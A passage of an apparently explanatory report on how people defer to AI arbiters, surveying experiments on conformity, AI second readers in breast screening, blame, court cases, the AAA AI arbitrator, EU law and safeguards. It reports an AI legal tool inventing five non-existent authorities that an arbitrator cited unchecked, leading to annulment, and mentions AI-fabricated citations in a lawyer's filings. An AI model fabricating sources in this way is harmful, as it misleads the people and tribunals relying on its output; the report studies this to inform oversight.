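*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether consulting several AI systems helps people avoid one system's mistakes. Its 348 participants each worked alone and made 50 predictions about one of three things: whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. For each prediction, they gave an answer, read advice and explanations from one, three or five AI systems, and then answered again. Every AI system was right in exactly 35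 of the 50 cases.

People with three advisers did better than people with one on income (about 74% right against 71%) and on dating (68% against 64%). The number of advisers made no significant difference on reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any subject. The single adviser on dating was right 70% of the time, so the typical person who had it would have scored higher by accepting all its recommendations. These people therefore lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

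Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. The table shows what people with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |
| Switched to the majority's answer when it was right: income | 90% | 46% |
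| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |

When one AI dissented, people were much more likely to keep a correct answer but less likely to correct a wrong one. Overall, when they initially disagreed with the majority, they ended up right 47% to 51% of the time if one AI dissented and 53% to 57% if none did. Dissent may not explain these differences, because the researchers did not assign it at random. It arose where the AIs' predictions differed, and those cases may have been harder.

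Giving weight to unanimous advice is reasonable if the advisers make different mistakes. Suppose three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. In cases with two possible answers, they will all be right 34.3% of the time and all wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer will be right about 93% of the time. But if the three are copies of one system and always give the same answer, their unanimous answer will be right only 70% of the time. A team can't tell from three matching rulings whether the AIs' errors are independent. Tsuchiya and Baba trained their AIs on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors, and language models with similar training may too.

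Some participants treated the majority's view as evidence of the right answer, and others described feeling pressure to agree. One wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along". Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change how often people followed them, so making AI arbiters look more like machines would probably do little to reduce conformity.

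### Reasons that change private opinions

People in groups can also hide their disagreement, so it can be hard to tell whether anyone has noticed a problem. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else give it. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted his method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Their 165 participants in Russia included a control group who answered without influence.

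In one condition, each participant joined a video call with six actors who gave identical answers, most of them contrary to the control group's usual view. In two other conditions, participants heard answers from what they believed was an AI system, but a hidden person was playing recordings of a synthetic voice. One version gave only its answer, while the other added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. Participants answered aloud, then filled in a form on their own.

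The AI that gave reasons moved people's choices about as much as the human majority did, and significantly more than the AI that gave none. On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the first two runs from roughly −0.19 to 0.40, so the human majority could have been considerably more influential. The index is also confusingly defined. It measures distance from the control group's answers, but a smaller distance counts as more conformity to answers that contradicted that group.

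The difference between public and private answers is easier to interpret. With the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on the form, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons. People apparently went along with the actors to avoid standing out, but kept their own view. Those who followed the AI's reasoning generally wrote the same answer they had given aloud, which suggests that it had persuaded them.

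If the same thing happened with an AI arbiter, a private poll would uncover some of the objections that colleagues suppress in front of each other, but few of the mistakes that the arbiter had persuaded them to accept. The experiment doesn't show how many mistakes people would accept, because its dilemmas had no agreed right answers. Participants who heard the AI's answers without reasons often dismissed it as badly trained or, in one person's words, "a soulless machine". Giving reasons may therefore lead people to accept sound rulings they would otherwise dismiss, as well as bad rulings they should reject.

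### AI systems as members of the group

An AI system can influence a group just by taking part, even if it has no authority. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and language models into groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, saw each other's descriptions, and received a score for how similar the descriptions were. Nobody told the participants what to call the shape, so any shared description had to emerge from the group.

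The share of AI members affected both how strongly a group agreed and what it agreed on. Compared with an all-human group, agreement was 8% stronger when an eighth of the members were AI, 23% weaker when a third were, and 15% weaker when half were. Agreement recovered when three-quarters were AI, but the people in that group had adopted the AI members' way of describing the shape. Human-led groups used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the mostly AI group listed triangles and squares. The people in the mostly AI group also said they agreed less with the final description.

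Afterwards, participants looked at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt that partner's wording. They were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, except in the group with three-quarters AI members, where the pattern reversed. This is modest evidence of resistance to AI, since the ratings measure stated willingness rather than behavior, and participants may have guessed that a partner was an AI because they disliked its wording. The reversal comes from one group with only six people in it.

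People can discount an AI member's views only if they know which member is the AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) assigned 905 people to three-member chats on an analytical, ethical or creative task, without telling them that some members might be AI. Participants recognised AI members 31% of the time and mistook human members for AI 28% of the time, so they could barely tell the difference.

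Some AI members had instructions to be supportive and others to challenge what people said. One contrarian AI lowered both the quality of the discussion and how safe people felt speaking up by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A supportive AI improved the discussion but made no clear difference to how safe people felt. Yet on the analytical task, ranking items for surviving a winter crash, people who had worked with one contrarian AI improved their own rankings more than people in all-human groups. There was no such benefit on the other tasks.

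An AI that challenges everyone might therefore help a team detect errors while making members less willing to object to them. The survival task could not show this reluctance because participants gave their final rankings privately. In the Saturday dispute, someone would have to object in front of Ines and Karl.

### Arbitrators who can overrule an AI

Under-deference is easier to measure in breast screening than in workplace disputes, since doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. In Britain's national programme, two readers examine each mammogram (breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for tests. Other readers arbitrate when the two disagree and, at some centres, also when both want a recall.

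Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google for 45,602 women at two London centres. The scans were old enough that the researchers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within about three years. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated in pairs and could see the AI's marks on the scans.

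The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 wrong recalls (74%) and 93 of its correct ones. A review increases the number of correct decisions if more than half of its reversals are right, and about 96% of these were. But a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment, so the arbitrators can't be judged only by the number of correct decisions.

The original screening had missed 80 of the 93 cancers. These 80 were found between screenings or at the next one, three years later. The published percentages imply that the AI had recalled about 105 women with such cancers, so the arbitrators overruled roughly three-quarters of those correct recalls. They were good at rejecting the AI's false alarms, but they rejected its correct recalls for these hardest cancers at almost the same rate.

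The arbitrators may have had good reasons for overruling the AI. In 36 of the 84 wrongly overruled cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had failed to mark it correctly. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue in the area the AI had marked was right to doubt that evidence, even though the AI's verdict was correct. Colleagues could also reverse an AI arbiter's sound ruling if it cited the wrong message as support.

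The arbitrators also had earlier scans, which the AI did not analyse, for about 70 of the 93 women. They said these scans had changed their decision in around two-thirds of those cases. Lange counts such extra information as one ground for departing from a reliable system, but here the arbitrators still reached the wrong answer, so having it can be a good reason to review a verdict without being a good reason to reverse it.

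Pairing a human reader with AI did no worse than pairing two human readers, within the margin the researchers had set, and saved an estimated 36% to 44% of reading time. But arbitration removed most of the AI pairing's advantage in finding cancer early. Before arbitration, when the second reader was AI, at least one reader had flagged about 33% of the cancers that emerged later, compared with 14% when both readers were human. After arbitration, the figures were 8% and 6%. Arbitrators had discarded about 75% of the early flags from the AI pairing and 59% of those from the human pairing. They may have discarded more from the AI pairing because they distrusted AI or because the AI had marked the wrong places.

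### Does it matter that the first reader was an AI?

Researchers have to vary what people know about the first reader to separate distrust from a difference in the quality of the readings. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues did this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists reviewed a first reader's marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. At random, the marks came from an AI or one of five radiologists, and the researchers revealed or concealed which.

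Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was and in 13.6% when they did not. The paper's abstract attributes this increase to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but its results cover cases where either identity was revealed. Knowing the source may have helped whichever it was, for instance by helping readers work out which kinds of mistake to look for, since they had all received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures beforehand.

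The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was AI, after adjusting for whether the first reading was right. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that second readers scrutinized AI more closely. However, the estimate includes readings where the source was hidden, so the kind of errors the AI made may explain part of the effect. Second readers were better at catching obvious mistakes than plausible ones. They dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those about masses.

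The extra corrections did not make up for the AI's extra errors. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one. Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, seven when they knew the first reader's identity and six when they did not, so there is no sign that knowing it caused these mistakes. Nearly 40% of the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so the radiologists were probably more alert than usual.

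Disclosing that an AI read a scan is also different from describing the AI as neutral. Radiologists are not in dispute with each other over a scan, so they mainly care whether the AI is accurate. None of these experiments varied how neutral the AI was said to be. To test whether a reputation for neutrality makes teams less likely to catch an arbiter's mistakes, researchers could plant the same errors in the rulings every team receives and tell only some of the teams that outside auditors had found the arbiter impartial.

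### Who takes the blame, and does that make anyone check?

People may check an AI more carefully if they expect to answer for its mistakes. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which participants judged responsibility for a harmful mistake by a pair processing bank loans, where it was unclear which of the two had caused it. In the first study, 302 people imagined being one of the pair. They rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a person. Across all four studies, participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a person, whether they were judging themselves or somebody else.

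The researchers suggest that people blame the person more than the AI because they see the AI as having less freedom to act otherwise, so they hold the person responsible for questioning or overriding it. Their second study supports this explanation. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and that belief statistically accounted for the difference in blame, while beliefs about whether the AI has a mind did not.

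Expecting blame gives a person a reason to check, but the studies measured only how people assigned responsibility after a mistake. They also involved one human and one AI, and the reason to check can weaken in a larger group. Suppose an arbiter's ruling has a 10% chance of being wrong, letting a wrong ruling stand brings 30 points of blame, and a careful check takes 2 points of effort and always finds the error. One person reviewing alone avoids an expected loss of 3 points by checking, which is more than the effort required. If five colleagues would share the blame equally, each avoids an expected loss of only 0.6 points, which is less than the effort required. Each may also assume that somebody else has already checked.

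Blame could also discourage people from overruling an AI. If colleagues judge a mistake more harshly when someone made it against the AI's advice, the safest course is to accept the ruling. The loan studies did not compare mistakes made against the AI's advice with mistakes made by following it. And nobody expects blame for an error that will never be discovered, which may be true of a wrong ruling about who agreed to work on Saturday.

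## What have arbitrators and courts made of AI in deciding disputes?

Courts have had few chances to rule on AI in arbitration, and the clearest decision so far concerns a human arbitrator who trusted an AI tool. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court judge annulled an award because the legal authorities it relied on did not exist. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted with AI.

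### An award resting on invented cases

The Osman health centre houses and cares for adults on behalf of a public health authority in Montreal. It claimed C$1,225,000 for 23 months when it said it had places ready but was not paid. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement, either Osman or its association, ARIHQ, then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024.

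The two sides had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten, and the case went to Michel Jeanniot. He held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August because the notice had come too late. He defended the 90-day limit in his award by citing five authorities that did not exist: a law article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award.

Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award that November, just within the three months the law allows. Their first ground was public policy. They argued that the 90-day limit broke a rule in Quebec's Civil Code that forbids contracts from changing limitation periods, the time within which a person must sue. The period for breach of contract is three years.

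Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this ground. A court hearing such a challenge can't correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, even mistakes about a rule of public policy, and can intervene only if the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. This result didn't conflict with them, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a contract that gave a builder 120 days to give notice of a claim.

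The second ground was that Jeanniot had departed from the agreed procedure by handing part of his decision to AI. Sheehan accepted this ground, annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. He reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision, and that arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret so that the award reflects their opinion alone. He also stressed the value of writing reasons. The Court of Appeal had once remarked that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

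### Where assistance becomes delegation

Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use clerks, researchers and translators, and he saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. Delegation begins when somebody or something else takes over the reasoning, so that the arbitrator is no longer responsible for it. The health authority cited earlier rulings that accepted immigration officers' use of a program called Chinook. Sheehan replied that Chinook only displays applicants' information in a convenient form, and that the officers make the decisions.

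He added that an award with false references, or one drafted with AI, should not always be set aside. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, how much it damaged the process and how much it affected the award. Here the invented authorities were the only legal support for Jeanniot's reasoning, and a party could reasonably think that checking them would have made him reconsider.

Jeanniot had treated the deadline as a "forfeiture" clause, one that ends a person's right to sue, and had cited invented cases to show that a contract can create one. Sheehan says elsewhere in the judgment that only legislation can. But he also indicates that the deadline could be valid as a requirement to give notice. The annulment corrected how Jeanniot reached his result but did not establish that the result was wrong, so a new arbitrator could check every citation and still dismiss the claim.

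According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, Jeanniot told a trade publication that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, without meaning to alter the reasoning. He did not check the authorities, saying he had "relied in good faith on the integrity and reliability of the service used".

If that is right, the AI did not decide the case, and "delegation" is too strong a word. But he still plainly deferred, because he accepted the authorities based on where they came from. This also removed the benefit of writing reasons, since authorities can't change anyone's mind if nobody reads them.

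Professional guidance is stricter than the judgment. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advises arbitrators not to delegate legal research or analysis to AI tools if it could influence a decision (quoted in Arbitration Matters, *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*). Jeanniot might have thought he was complying, because he believed he had already made his decision.

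### How the error came to light

The losing side could find the mistake because the award's written reasons included reference numbers that anyone could look up. The numbers for the three court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service, SOQUIJ, confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist. The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence before concluding that AI was involved. Sheehan held that the ordinary civil standard of proof, more likely than not, was enough.

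Osman and ARIHQ also had a strong motive to check. Even a 1% chance of eventually recovering C$1,225,000 is worth C$12,250, and Mayer Brown's lawyers estimate that checking a citation takes only minutes. Karl has far less to gain from checking a ruling about one Saturday. He can find a dated message in the chat log if the AI arbiter quotes one, but he has nothing to look up if it refers only to "the overall pattern of messages".

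The award would very probably have stood if the citations had been real, even if the reasoning had been poor. Quebec courts can't annul an award for being wrong or unreasonable, and Sheehan cited an earlier ruling that protects even a decision that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". Osman could still have alleged delegation, but would have needed other evidence, which is hard to get because deliberations are secret. If AI tools invent fewer citations in future, this kind of deference will be harder to detect, even if arbitrators check no more than Jeanniot did.

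Sheehan noted that on appeal, by contrast, a court with power to examine the merits might uphold a correct decision despite a breach of procedure.

Courts elsewhere might not have annulled the award. In England, according to Mayer Brown, the challenger would have to show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the irregularity. French law allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator, which would help a party who could prove that AI had made the decision. American courts can overturn awards on very few grounds, and David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough.

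### A suspicion that no court tested

An American court faced a similar complaint in *LaPaglia v. Valve* but never ruled on it. John LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam. In his *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, he objected, among other things, that the arbitrator had combined his claims with those of 22 other people, and he accused the arbitrator of outsourcing the decision to AI.

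According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, part of the evidence was that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the winter holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned having used ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

The petition, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), also relied on the text of the arbitrator's decision. It listed statements there that neither side had put in evidence, such as a claim that the games platform Roblox had done well with horror. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox passage, and its answer pointed to AI.

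This evidence is much weaker than the evidence in Quebec. A citation is false if its reference number leads to the wrong case, and five false citations are hard to explain innocently. The remark about Roblox shows only that a fact came from outside the case, and a hurried human could have added it from memory. The clerk also deferred to ChatGPT on whether the arbitrator had deferred to an AI, although ChatGPT had no record of who wrote the passage.

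Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for submitting citations that AI had fabricated. It also complained that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 judgment that does not contain it.

Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed LaPaglia's petition in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered. As LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains, the Federal Arbitration Act does not itself give federal courts jurisdiction over such a challenge. LaPaglia needed another basis for jurisdiction, but the one he relied on requires more than $75,000 to be in dispute, and his case did not meet that threshold. Someone challenging an award over a modest bonus could face the same obstacle in federal court.

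### An AI that drafts the award by agreement

Jeanniot used AI without the parties' agreement. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers disputes, instead asks for the parties' agreement at the start. It launched its AI arbitrator for construction cases in November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to its *AI Arbitrator* page, the arbitrator now also takes commercial disputes. Both kinds of case must have only two parties and be decided on documents, without live witnesses.

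The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page describe the process:

1. The claimant agrees to the rules, describes the dispute and pays $2,500. The other side has ten working days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and any existing agreement to use the AAA leads to an ordinary arbitration.
2. The parties take turns to submit arguments and evidence, with ten working days for each round.
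3. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties correct the summaries or comment on them.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's list.
5. The human edits the AI's summary of the main issues and comments on its analysis of them. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The human approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award, normally within five working days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

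Under the rules, both sides consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The web page advertises "100% Human Judgment", with a human always deciding the outcome. Both descriptions can be accurate if the human really reconsiders the case, but that person starts from the AI's account of the facts, its analysis and its proposed result. The rules don't specify how much of the original evidence the human must read. Experiments are needed to determine whether people reviewing a machine's draft catch its mistakes.

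The parties see the summaries, so they can catch some mistakes themselves, but they never see the AI's analysis or its draft award. After the human arbitrator signs the award, the parties have ten working days to request corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors only. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding any other errors.

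The human arbitrator must also disclose any relationship or interest that might cast doubt on their impartiality, and the AAA will replace them if a party objects on grounds of bias. The rules have no such procedure for the software. The AAA trained the first version on its own past construction awards, so if those tended to favour contractors over owners, for example, the system could have learned to do the same.

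Arbitration Matters suggests that parties who have agreed to let AI decide some or all of their dispute will have very little room to seek annulment of the award. But their agreement is not evidence that the AI is accurate or impartial.

The published figures concern speed and cost. The AAA reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. It also told Bloomberg Government that the system could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40–50% if the low and high ends of the ranges correspond. Parties who used all the time the rules allow would need at least 45 working days, or nine weeks, so the shorter times depend on parties filing early or on counting the days from a later start.

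The first of these figures came from early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The AAA's current page doesn't list the number of completed cases or how often the human arbitrator changed the draft. The rate of changes would be especially useful, though a low rate could mean either good drafts or careless review.

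The AAA expects to extend the system to employment disputes eventually. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, expects more resistance in labour arbitration because workers' livelihoods are at stake. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly.

### What European law requires

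The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on AI intended for uses it calls high-risk. These include helping a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's preamble limits the dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. That category would cover a system that drafts binding awards, but probably not one that summarises a team meeting.

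Worker management is a separate high-risk category. It covers AI intended for decisions about working terms, promotion or dismissal, for assigning tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance. An AI manager that scored Ines and Karl for reliability and used the scores to assign shifts would be high-risk, whether or not it was described as an arbitrator.

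The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" and can disregard, override or reverse that output. Organisations using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which would help the team leader who has to defend a ruling she can't change.

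Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. People can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A dismissal could qualify, but a dispute over a single Saturday rarely would.

Some systems in these categories are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, such as those intended only to improve the result of a completed human task. Adding authorities to a finished award, as Jeanniot describes, seems close to this exception, which suggests that late, apparently minor help can matter more than lawmakers assumed.

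The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, has applied since 2 February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It would rule out an AI mediator that inferred anger from employees' voices, but not one that inferred it only from their written words. Under the original text, the high-risk duties described here would start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for these categories.

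## Which safeguards make deference better placed?

European law would require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it, but that power helps only if somebody notices a mistake and is willing to contest it. Some safeguards are meant to help people notice mistakes, some to make it easier to object, and some to reduce the arbiter's bias. Researchers have tested them mostly on puzzles, fact-checking and imaginary court cases, and rarely on disputes between colleagues.

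### Judging before seeing the verdict

The simplest way to help team members detect an AI arbiter's errors is to have them write down their own decision before they see the arbiter's. People who see a verdict first tend to adjust from it instead of forming their own judgment, which psychologists call anchoring.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In the first, 150 Spanish participants read three criminal cases with witness statements and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave an assessment that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half judged each case before seeing the assessment, and the rest judged it afterwards.

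In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment. But when the first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their answers, only 43% were right, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group at the same stage. Of the 74 people who had judged first, 32 gave the right final answer, only 10 adopted the AI's, and the other 32 settled on "medium". In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, those who judged first again made better private judgements but no better final ones.

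A written judgement is therefore most useful if it isn't changed later. If Karl's colleagues each record a view and then revise it after reading the arbiter's ruling, they may lose most of the benefit. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide first, using AI for a second opinion, and having a third party make the final decision when the two disagree, but they did not test that arrangement.

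People are also easier to sway when they are unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that an unhelpful assistant persuaded participants 61% of the time when they had little confidence in their first answer. The figure fell to 21% when participants were very confident and had feedback showing that the assistant was consistently unhelpful. A team deciding who agreed to work on Saturday may lack both confidence and feedback, since the evidence is often ambiguous and nobody tells the team the right answer later.

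Judging first is one of several techniques that interrupt automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which such techniques reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did, but it also cites an experiment in which three of the techniques failed when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the most effective techniques frustrating or cumbersome. A busy team may therefore soon start writing down the first thing that comes to mind.

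### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations can make people less likely to detect an AI's errors, although they too are meant to improve detection, by giving people reasoning to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people accept more wrong recommendations as well as more right ones. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also describes studies in which explanations increased reliance.

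The effect seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which part of a pattern was missing. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy barely changed, at 49%, but they became more confident.

The researchers later gave 80 people questions from the American law school entrance test, which require verbal reasoning. The AI was right on six questions out of ten.

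| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who read the AI's own explanation did better than the AI alone, and even they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. These figures are rough because each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one was probably copied by mistake.

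A dispute about a written rule and a chat log is more like the verbal questions than the puzzles, which is some reason to ask an AI arbiter for its reasoning. But a law school question contains everything needed to answer it. If the log leaves out the condition Karl stated in the corridor, an argument based on it that looks sound could make colleagues more confident in the wrong ruling.

People may be less likely to follow an arbiter's mistakes if it shows them only its evidence than if it explains its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check whether sentences written by an AI were accurate, with ten different amounts of help from a second AI. The study concentrated on 280 sentences the second AI was unsure about. When the second AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence did worse than people who had no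 help. People who saw only the search results and quotations it had found did not. They were right 64% of the time when its hidden verdict was wrong, compared with 62% without help, and 79% of the time when it was right, compared with 71% without help.

Before giving a verdict, an AI arbiter could do the same by quoting the rule on swaps and the dated messages, which are quick to look up. *AI Watchdog* describes five earlier studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task from scratch.

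But the benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, who had more practice by then, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than they were with no help. A team that keeps the same display for years should not assume it still works.

Stated confidence has a similar weakness. None of the 280 verdicts had a confidence score above 62%, yet people still over-relied on verdicts shown with their scores. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI that expresses uncertainty in the first person, but this helps only if the AI's uncertain answers are more likely to be wrong than its other answers.

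Confidence was more useful for choosing whether the AI or people should decide. Jain and colleagues ran their AI 50 times on each sentence and measured how often the runs agreed. They accepted its verdict when agreement was above 62% and otherwise used the majority view of several people. This method was 89.3% accurate over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's evidence. A team could similarly run each dispute through the arbiter several times and settle it without the arbiter if the ruling changes. Like the swap test, this would miss any bias that affects every run.

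### Showing people the arbiter's bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried to counter bias by showing it to the people making decisions. They asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole in cases where records showed whether the person later reoffended. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of how unequally the AI supposedly treated ethnic groups.

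A participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates differed by an average of 27 percentage points when the participant worked alone, 17 with a recommendation, and 11 with both a recommendation and the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The researchers conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Over that many decisions, an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but this calculation suggests that chance could explain most of the improvement. A general reminder that AI can be biased has also had uncertain effects. Measuring the arbiter's bias directly, beginning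 with the swap test, would be safer for a team than warning people and hoping they correct for it.

### Help for the person who disagrees

Someone who has noticed a mistake may still need help to object. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of help with 96 people in 24 online groups. Each group of three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random, had to choose a new team leader or a contractor. The instructions led seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. The seniors also believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus.

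Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a chatbot questioned the emerging consensus after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the chatbot private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors could not tell which of the chatbot's messages had come from the junior.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
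|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the decision process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The anonymous channel was meant to protect juniors but left them feeling less safe. Interviews suggest this was because the seniors often dismissed the chatbot ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and a junior whose own point was behind the message felt the dismissal personally. They also suggest that when the chatbot made only its own arguments, juniors were not alone in disagreeing and lost nothing if the seniors ignored it.

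About 80% of the decisions still matched what the seniors wanted. Neither option was correct, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of help would get a mistake corrected. Only 12 juniors tried each kind. The experiment also conflicts with Yan and colleagues' earlier one, in which a contrarian AI made people feel less safe speaking up. One possible reason is that the juniors were already outnumbered and the chatbot challenged the people they disagreed with.

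These results suggest that a separate chatbot that argues against each of an AI arbiter's rulings is a better safeguard than a box for anonymous complaints. If Ines's colleague thinks the ruling is wrong, the chatbot's objection gives her an opening to speak under her own name. But the chatbot could also waste time by challenging sound rulings, and people who see it object to everything may learn to ignore it.

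### Human review

A "human in the loop", who can change a system's decisions, is meant to help people detect errors and object to them. But this safeguard can make people more willing to use the system without making its decisions more accurate.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. For each block of five pupils, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

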